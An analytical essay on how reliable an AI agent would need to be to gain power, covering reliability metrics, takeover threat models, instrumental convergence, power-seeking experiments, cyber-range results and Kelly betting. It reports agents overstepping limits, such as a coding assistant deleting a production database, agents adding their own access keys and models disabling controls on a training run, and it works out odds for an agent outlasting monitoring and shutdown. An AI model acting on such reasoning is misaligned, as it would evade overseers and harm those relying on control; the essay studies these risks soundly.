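# How reliable must an AI system be to gain power and influence?

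## The question and the ways of measuring reliability

An AI agent is software that pursues an objective over many steps. It makes a plan, runs commands or sends messages, checks the results and adjusts the plan. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and companies use them to write code, run servers and deal with customers. Some researchers expect that more capable agents could gain money, position or influence that nobody meant them to have. How seriously to take that prospect depends in part on how reliable an agent would have to be to do this, since today's agents still make mistakes, some of them serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

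Some people find such failures reassuring, because a plan to take power from people who want to keep it would have many stages. It would depend on humans, who are hard to predict, and on steps that no one can rehearse, such as running a secret organisation across several countries. An agent that failed at a crucial stage would give itself away, and its operators would switch it off. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work). In the comments, its writer argues that subjugating humanity would require near-perfection across a range of fields.

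Others answer that powerful people make mistakes constantly, and that nobody would hold power if mistakes ruled a person out. Generals lose battles but still win wars. Investors back companies that fail and presidents sign laws that backfire, yet many of them stay rich or stay in office. An AI system might likewise make frequent mistakes and still gain power, particularly if it could try again. One commenter in the same discussion imagines a system that slowly accumulates wealth and power by exploiting human conflicts.

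The two sides partly talk past each other, because "making mistakes" covers several different things, and so does "gaining power".

### Reliability, hit rate and edge

Reliability is the probability that a system correctly does a given task, or one step of it. Suppose an agent runs a hundred commands to move a company's email to a new server. Its reliability per step is the probability that it gets any one command right, and its reliability over the whole task is the probability that the email works at the end. Either figure can be much higher than the other. If every command must be right and nobody checks them, small error rates per step add up to a large chance of failing the task. If the agent can read an error message and try something else, it may take many wrong steps and still finish.

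Even a success rate for whole tasks doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Of two agents that each succeed half the time, one might always solve the same half of its tasks and fail the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference, which they call consistency, by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, on a set of research-assistant questions and a simulation of airline customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. That score averages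 consistency, robustness to faults and reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

An agent pursuing a goal may recover from an inconsistent failure by trying again, but an agent that always misunderstands a certain kind of contract will misunderstand the next one too, and so will every copy of it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure with a standard statistical decomposition, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part of the error that a model repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is. That share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look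 more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which is a research version of the reassuring view.

The inference goes some way beyond the data. The study tested language models from 2025, mostly on tasks with known right answers, and none of the tasks involved gaining anything. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent only on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also observe that asking the model again (resampling) often fixes a random failure, so incoherence protects people best where an agent gets a single attempt.

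Reliability also assumes that a task has a right and a wrong result. Many of the decisions that bring people money or position look more like bets, which call for other measures. The *hit rate* is the share of decisions or bets that turn out well, whatever their size. An *edge* is a positive average gain per decision. A trader who is wrong seven times in ten has a hit rate of 30 per cent, which would be unacceptable for a pharmacist. But she sells her losing positions early and holds on to the winning ones, so her typical win is several times as large as her typical loss. Over a year she makes money, so she has an edge. Her reliability at the narrower task of entering orders may still be close to perfect, and it needs to be, because an extra zero could wipe out the year's profit.

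A different trader might be right nineteen times in twenty and lose everything on the twentieth trade because he had borrowed to make it. That loss is a *fatal error*, a failure after which the agent cannot try again. For a trader it is bankruptcy, for a chief executive it may be removal by the board, and for an AI system it may be shutdown. The other measures don't capture fatal errors well, because they count or average over many decisions. Rabanser and colleagues keep the severity of harm out of their overall score for the same reason. Otherwise, an agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would get a fairly high score.

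### Power, influence and power-seeking

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes through control of money, people, institutions or machines. Influence is the ability to change what others believe or do without commanding them. A newspaper columnist may have a lot of influence but almost no power, while the paper's owner has the power to dismiss her even if nobody listens to his opinions. Influence can lead to power, as when a popular writer wins an election, and power can lead to influence, as when a rich man buys a newspaper.

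In AI safety, power-seeking means action by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. A trading program that makes its owner rich, as instructed, is not seeking power in this sense, but it would be if it moved some of the profit to an account that only it could use. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures power-seeking by counting whatever an agent takes beyond what its task requires. For example, if an agent told to set up remote login on a server also adds its own key to the administrator's account, it has given itself lasting access that the task did not require.

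A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, offers a well-known example with six steps, all by the year 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
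2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
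6. That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each step assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later, and called the estimate highly unstable. A system that makes many mistakes can still cause expensive damage, but it is much less clear whether it could go on to disempower people permanently against their resistance.

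### Why many goals favour gaining resources

The threat model depends on an AI system having a reason to want power. The usual explanation is that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease needs laboratories, an agent that wants to prove theorems needs computers, and money buys both. Both agents also have a reason to keep running, since they can't pursue their goals if they are switched off. So an agent may pursue money, computing power and its own survival without valuing any of them for their own sake. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means.

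Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the idea with decision theory. Each position an agent might be in offers a set of "lotteries", probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by some strategy. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and more. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that nothing is known about its goals, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent can achieve anything from the stronger position that it could from the weaker one, and for some goals the additional lotteries are better, so it is more likely to choose the stronger position. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as additional money, energy or computing power roughly does, the agent chooses the stronger position with probability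 1 and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it.

In most real choices, neither set of lotteries contains the other, because taking one job, for example, closes off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will mainly want the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that likes very few outcomes will want the power to make those more likely. He concludes that instrumental convergence has some truth to it but may predict less than its supporters hope.

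Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step in the argument. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control, just as most people want a salary but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

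Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It shows, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most agents would enter that network. An agent with any understanding of its situation would presumably treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, but then we can learn little about what the agent wants from the number of states available to it.

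This is a strong reply to arguments that go directly from usefulness to world domination. It is a weaker reply to the modest claim that agents with ordinary tasks will sometimes find reasons to acquire more than people gave them, which has some experimental support. Azarm and colleagues had seven leading models work as system administrators in a sealed test environment, over 2,800 tasks. After they corrected for errors in the automated grading, the rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5 per cent, depending on the model.

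Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office-like jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as covering a budget gap with another team's credits or disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut led to success, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in otherwise identical runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Theoffice-like environments were small, as were the acts, and some of the shortcuts would hardly count as gaining power.

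### Gaining, keeping and irreversible power

How reliable an agent must be depends on how much power is at stake and for how long. An agent trying to *gain some power*, such as a sum of money, a post in an organisation or a large audience, can often try many times, and a failed attempt does little harm. *Keeping power* is harder in one respect, because the agent now has something to lose. It must avoid fatal errors for as long as it holds on, while rivals, auditors or voters may be waiting for one. To gain *irreversible power*, meaning so much that nobody can take it back, an agent would have to overcome everyone with the means and the motive to stop it, and leave them no way to recover.

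Much of the dispute about mistakes concerns how far apart these levels are. *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* argues that an AI needs far less ability to attempt a takeover than to succeed, so many failed attempts would come first and put people on guard. A commenter doubts that the gap is wide. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, another post on the same forum, one participant says that a world-conquering agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant field. Another points out that running a multinational company, which people will want AI systems to do, takes many of the same skills.

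The amount of power an agent could gain also affects its motives. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt agents with almost any goal, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to pursue it. In a world of many competing actors, where even the strongest cannot hope for such power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what a particular agent will do.

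The careers of gamblers, founders, chief executives and politicians provide evidence mainly about gaining some power. They also provide some evidence about keeping it, since many of these people lost what they had won. They provide very little evidence about irreversible power, because no person or organisation has ever held power over all of humanity that nobody could take back.

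## Software agents: when every step must work and when one success is enough

The arithmetic behind both sides of the dispute is clearest for software agents. An agent needs a level of reliability that few people or machines reach if a single error ruins its plan, but a low success rate may be enough if it can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

### When every step must work

Suppose a plan has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any error ruins the plan. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the plan succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten steps, a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000. To have an even chance of getting through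 1,000 steps, it would need a 99.93 per cent chance of getting each one right.

This is the best argument that an AI system would need to be nearly perfect to take power from people. Such a plan could easily have thousands of steps, and raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent means eliminating nine out of every ten errors. The same formula applies to keeping power, because whoever holds power has to survive every month. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving each month, the chance of lasting ten years is about 30 per cent.

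But *p*ⁿ is the chance of success only if every error is final, and most errors in software aren't. Let *r* be the share of errors that an agent notices and fixes before they do lasting damage. The chance that a step fails permanently is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the plan succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ. If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 fails permanently, and the plan of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If it fixes 99 errors in 100, the plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

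Saving progress helps in a similar way. Suppose the agent divides the 1,000 steps into ten stages of 100 and can return to the start of a stage when something goes wrong. Each attempt at a stage works 37 per cent of the time, so ten attempts almost always include a success. With up to ten attempts per stage, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of completing all ten stages, even though it makes as many mistakes per step as before.

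Both remedies work only if the agent discovers its failure while it can still undo the damage. Programmers can use tests to find failures and backups to reverse them. Someone trying to recruit an accomplice has neither, since an official who receives a suspicious offer may report it and will remember it. So the argument from long chains is weak for work inside a computer but much stronger for the parts of a plan that involve other people.

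### METR's time horizon

It is hard to say how many steps a real task has, so researchers often use the time a skilled person needs as a rough substitute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its best-known measure on this idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

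METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. An agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

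METR next fits an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones. In its simplest form, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

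The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for an afternoon, because the human times come from people who are new to the project, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Agents also have more trouble noticing their own errors when no automatic test exists, so *r* is probably lower on such tasks too.

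### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the arithmetic of chains to METR's measurements. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, the agent's chance of success halves with every additional *h* of task length, where *h* is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2 to the power −*t*/*h*, which is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps.

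In the model, the horizon for any success rate *s* is *h* × log₂(1/*s*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about one seventieth. An agent that completes five-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about four minutes. Ord found that this one-parameter model fitted METR's 2025 data reasonably well.

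Newer estimates fit it less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the 50 and 80 per cent horizons for several models from METR's data file, which METR last updated in May 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the earlier figures for GPT-5. The last two columns of this table show the 80 per cent horizon that follows from each 50 per cent horizon, first with a constant hazard and then with the falling hazard that Ord later preferred.

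| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | 80% horizon if hazard falls (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |

The measured 80 per cent horizons are between a tenth and a fifth of the 50 per cent horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about a third. For a single model this could be chance, because the margins of error are very wide. The 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to about 61 hours at the 50 per cent level, and from 27 to 170 minutes at the 80 per cent level. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. Still, the ratio is below the constant-hazard prediction for all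 four models.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard by default because a reanalysis of METR's data had convinced him otherwise. The reanalysis used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is 2 to the power −(*t*/*h*)ᵏ. The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. The estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and usually close to 0.6. For people it was about 0.37.

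One likely reason for a falling hazard is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that has got far into a task is probably working on one it can do, so its chance of failing in the next minute is lower.

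The same effect makes an average error rate misleading for long plans. Imagine an agent that makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 90 per cent of steps right on the other half. It completes half of its tasks, but its average accuracy is 95 per cent per step, and raising that to the power of 100 gives an estimated success rate of 0.6 per cent.

So an agent with a falling hazard is more likely to complete very long tasks. For a task ten times as long as the 50 per cent horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a success rate of 0.1 per cent. With *k* at 0.6 the rate is about 6 per cent, and with the human value of 0.37 it is about 20 per cent. If these curves hold for projects that take months or years, which no one has tested, an unreliable agent is less likely to fail at a long plan than the constant-hazard model implies.

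A falling hazard makes very high reliability harder to reach. On a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50 per cent horizon, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 15 seconds. This figure is very uncertain. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long, and that the data do not settle which curve is right. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

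### How far to trust the horizons

Human working time is an imperfect measure of what AI systems find difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steeply. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also counts against a constant hazard per minute, which would make the success rate of any agent with a short horizon fall noticeably between two minutes and 30.

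The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Technical choices in fitting the curve can also change the results. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake of this kind, which lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

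The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler's variations all changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. When METR enlarged its task set in January, it estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). That same month, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half that, and Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative.

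By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do, and it now warns that estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks are unreliable. In November it published a new assessment with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

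If the pattern in the table still holds, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of four to eight hours. That would be enough for much useful work if someone checked it, but a long plan needs far higher reliability if no one can repair its errors.

### Consistency on easy questions

Real models still make occasional mistakes on very short tasks, where METR's logistic curve puts the error rate close to zero. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

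The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. With four tries, they could find a right answer in every family. Kelly and colleagues also counted a family as solved only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4 per cent. Some smaller models did far worse, and for one the gap between solving a family once and solving it consistently was 80 percentage points.

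Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They kept an original question only if at least one of five slightly older models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd to a human reviewer. Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. An agent that works mainly through written commands would have fewer of these problems.

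The models also could not check their answers, whereas an agent that miscounts the files in a folder can count them again with a command. The results are therefore evidence about *p*, the chance of getting a step right on the first try, but provide almost none about *r*, the share of errors that an agent repairs. They are consistent with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before, and extend it to the strongest models of late 2026 and to questions a child could answer.

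### When one success is enough

For some purposes, one right answer in four tries is enough. Someone who applies for a hundred grants needs only one to start a laboratory, and a burglar needs only one unlocked window. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 per cent per try, 14 tries give slightly better than even odds, and 60 tries give about 95 per cent. At 1 per cent per try, reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 tries.

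This formula also applies to people who guard against an agent, when they have to stop every harmful attempt. If a monitoring system stops 95 per cent of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 60 will probably get through.

Repetition can also make up for errors within a plan if the plan is fairly short. A plan of 100 steps with 99 per cent reliability per step works 37 per cent of the time, and five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 90 per cent. At the same reliability, an agent would need about 69,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan to have a 95 per cent chance of one success, so for long plans restarting is a poor substitute for repairing errors along the way.

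The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured success rates in the range where repeated attempts are useful. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can break in. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences and takes 32 steps to complete. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six.

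If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, those results would correspond to about 96.3 and 98.4 per cent reliability per step, so a small improvement at each step doubled the success rate of the whole. The early version would still have had an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, which makes it nearly good enough for an attacker who can make that many.

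### Failures with a shared cause

The formula for repeated attempts overstates the chance of success when the attempts share a cause of failure. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of success on each try, whatever the target, 60 tries at one target give it a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it instead always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the others, its average success rate is still 5 per cent, but 60 tries at a randomly chosen target give it only a 5 per cent chance, the same as one try.

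METR's figures for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours lie between these extremes. If we assume, for simplicity, that the model has an even chance on each task where its results were mixed, its overall success rate is one half. If its tries at a task were independent, ten of them would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance is about two thirds, because the model never completes a third of the tasks, however often it tries.

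Copies of an AI system are especially likely to fail together because they have the same training and the same blind spots, whereas people differ in experience and habits. Random variation in their outputs or different instructions will make the copies differ somewhat, but if the model lacks a piece of knowledge, every copy lacks it.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match or miss human answers on the same experiments. It attributes most of the difficulty to the experiments, so switching to another model is unlikely to close the gap with human answers. This is only indirect evidence about how models would fail at practical tasks, because the study measures resemblance to human judgements.

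An agent can partly avoid the problem by switching targets. If one company in twenty has a weakness the agent can exploit, trying 60 companies will find about three, while trying one company 60 times would usually find none. This works only while the companies' weaknesses are separate. If they all use the same software, a single update may fix every weakness on the same day.

### Failures that other people notice

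An agent can also keep trying only if it survives its failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of being detected, and the operators shut the agent down if they detect one. Each attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, leads to shutdown with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, and otherwise leaves the agent free to try again. If the agent continues until it succeeds or is shut down, its chance of succeeding is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

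An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success per try would almost always succeed eventually if nobody noticed its failures. If people notice one failure in a hundred, and stop the agent when they do, its chance of succeeding first is 84 per cent. That chance falls to 34 per cent if they notice one in ten, and to less than 10 per cent if they notice half. Monitoring that misses half of all failures can therefore still stop an unreliable agent most of the time. The same monitoring is less effective against a capable agent, since one with a 60 per cent chance per try would succeed before being stopped three times out of four.

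The calculation leaves out factors on both sides. The defenders may also notice a success and reverse it. If they notice an attempt too late to stop the agent, they may still strengthen their defences, which lowers *p* for the next attempt. The agent, in turn, may learn from its failures, and copies of it elsewhere may keep running when one is shut down. Having copies helps the agent less if the operators recognise that a fault in one is a fault in all of them.

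### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI reported results in which models had little need for repeated attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on its hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that specialists had reviewed the network's design and that its builders had not deliberately left a way in. A model therefore had to find a route that the builders did not know about.

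GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the testing equipment stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

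If every run cost as little as the fastest one, 60 runs would cost about $3,000, which many criminal groups could afford. But paying for more runs would probably not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model fails every run on a network and its successors succeed every time, the cause is more likely a missing ability than bad luck. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, succeeded on some runs of The Last Ones and failed on others, so a few more attempts would have been worth paying for.

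Twelve successes in 12 runs do not establish perfect reliability. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. All 12 runs were also against the same network, so they show that the model is consistent on one hard task, but not how many other networks it could enter.

The conditions were also favourable. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in cybersecurity, and Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. With nobody watching, *d* was zero, and a clumsy or noisy mistake only delayed the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience at once (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the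 UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some idea of how the models might do against people who are watching. It compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of short exercise. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target. Because the new model was hardly any better at avoiding detection, an active security team could make far more difference than the perfect score on Zero Energy suggests.

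## Gamblers and traders: how a small edge grows

Gamblers and traders make their money from a long series of decisions, whereas an intruder needs to get into a network only once. The intruder's earlier failures stop mattering once it is inside, but every gain or loss changes how much a gambler or trader can stake next time. How much they stake each time largely determines how fast an edge makes them rich and whether they last long enough to benefit from it.

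### The Kelly criterion

Suppose an agent can repeat the same bet as often as it likes. It wins with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The net odds are *b*, so a winning bet earns *b* pounds for each pound staked, and a losing bet loses the stake. The average profit per pound staked is *bp* − *q*, and the agent has an edge if this is positive. It still has to decide how much to stake.

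Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth but almost certainly ends in ruin. At even odds (*b* = 1) and with a 55 per cent chance of winning, average wealth rises by 10 per cent per bet. But a single loss leaves the agent with nothing, so the series of bets is like a task in which every step must succeed. After ten bets the agent has money left only if it won all ten, which happens about one time in 400.

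Suppose instead that it stakes a fixed fraction *f* of its current wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets a share *p* are wins and a share *q* are losses, so the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

*g* = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*).

This rate is highest where its slope is zero, which is where *pb*/(1 + *bf*) = *q*/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

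*f* = (*bp* − *q*)/*b*.

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, sets the fraction of wealth to bet at the edge divided by the odds. An agent without an edge should bet nothing. Wealth typically doubles after ln 2/*g* bets, where *g* is the expected growth in the natural log of wealth per bet.

| Chance of winning | Odds | Average profit per £1 staked | Kelly stake | Bets needed to double |
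|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | even | 10p | 10% of wealth | about 138 |
| 51% | even | 2p | 2% of wealth | about 3,500 |
| 30% | 4 to 1 | 50p | 12.5% of wealth | about 25 |

The agent that is wrong 70 per cent of the time doubles its money fastest. At odds of 4 to 1, it needs to win one bet in five to break even, and it wins three in ten. The agent that wins 51 per cent of its bets is right far more often but has a much smaller edge.

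An agent's profit in a market depends on how its estimates compare with the price. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for how fast an agent's wealth grows if it faces fair odds and spreads its money in proportion to its beliefs. The growth rate is *D*(truth, market) − *D*(truth, agent), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The agent's wealth grows if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. A mediocre forecaster can therefore profit from a less accurate market, while one who is right nine times in ten earns nothing if the odds are already as accurate.

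Some people have used this method successfully on a large scale. Edward Thorp applied it to blackjack and then to securities, and Bill Benter and Alan Woods applied it to horse races in Hong Kong. Benter combined his statistical model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and he staked less than the full Kelly amount in case his estimates were wrong. He also had to account for how his own bets moved the odds. In theory, a bettor who is right 55 per cent of the time turns $10,000 into $10 billion in about 2,800 bets, but in practice the edge shrinks as the stakes grow, because few people will accept very large bets at the same price.

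### How an agent with an edge goes broke

An agent can lose money on favourable bets by staking too much. For the 55 per cent bettor, growth peaks at a stake of 10 per cent of wealth and falls to about zero at 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, average wealth after 100 bets is about 12 times the starting amount, but the typical bettor has only half the starting amount left. A few very lucky bettors account for the high average.

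Overestimating an edge has the same effect. If the true chance of winning is 55 per cent but the agent believes it is 60 per cent, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 20 per cent of the agent's wealth, and that wealth stops growing. If the agent believes the chance is 65 per cent, it stakes 30 per cent and its wealth typically halves every 43 bets. Careful gamblers therefore use "fractional Kelly", staking a half or a quarter of what the formula gives. Half the Kelly stake reduces the growth rate by only about a quarter.

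Fixed-size stakes carry a different danger, because they don't shrink as the money runs out. Suppose an agent with *k* units of capital bets one unit at a time at even odds, winning each bet with probability *p* and losing with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Let *R* be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its current level. It can do so by losing the next bet, or by winning it and later falling two units, so *R* = *q* + *pR*². This equation has two solutions, 1 and *q*/*p*, and *R* is *q*/*p* if the agent has an edge (*p* > *q*). To lose everything, the agent must fall by one unit *k* times, so its chance of eventual ruin is (*q*/*p*)ᵏ.

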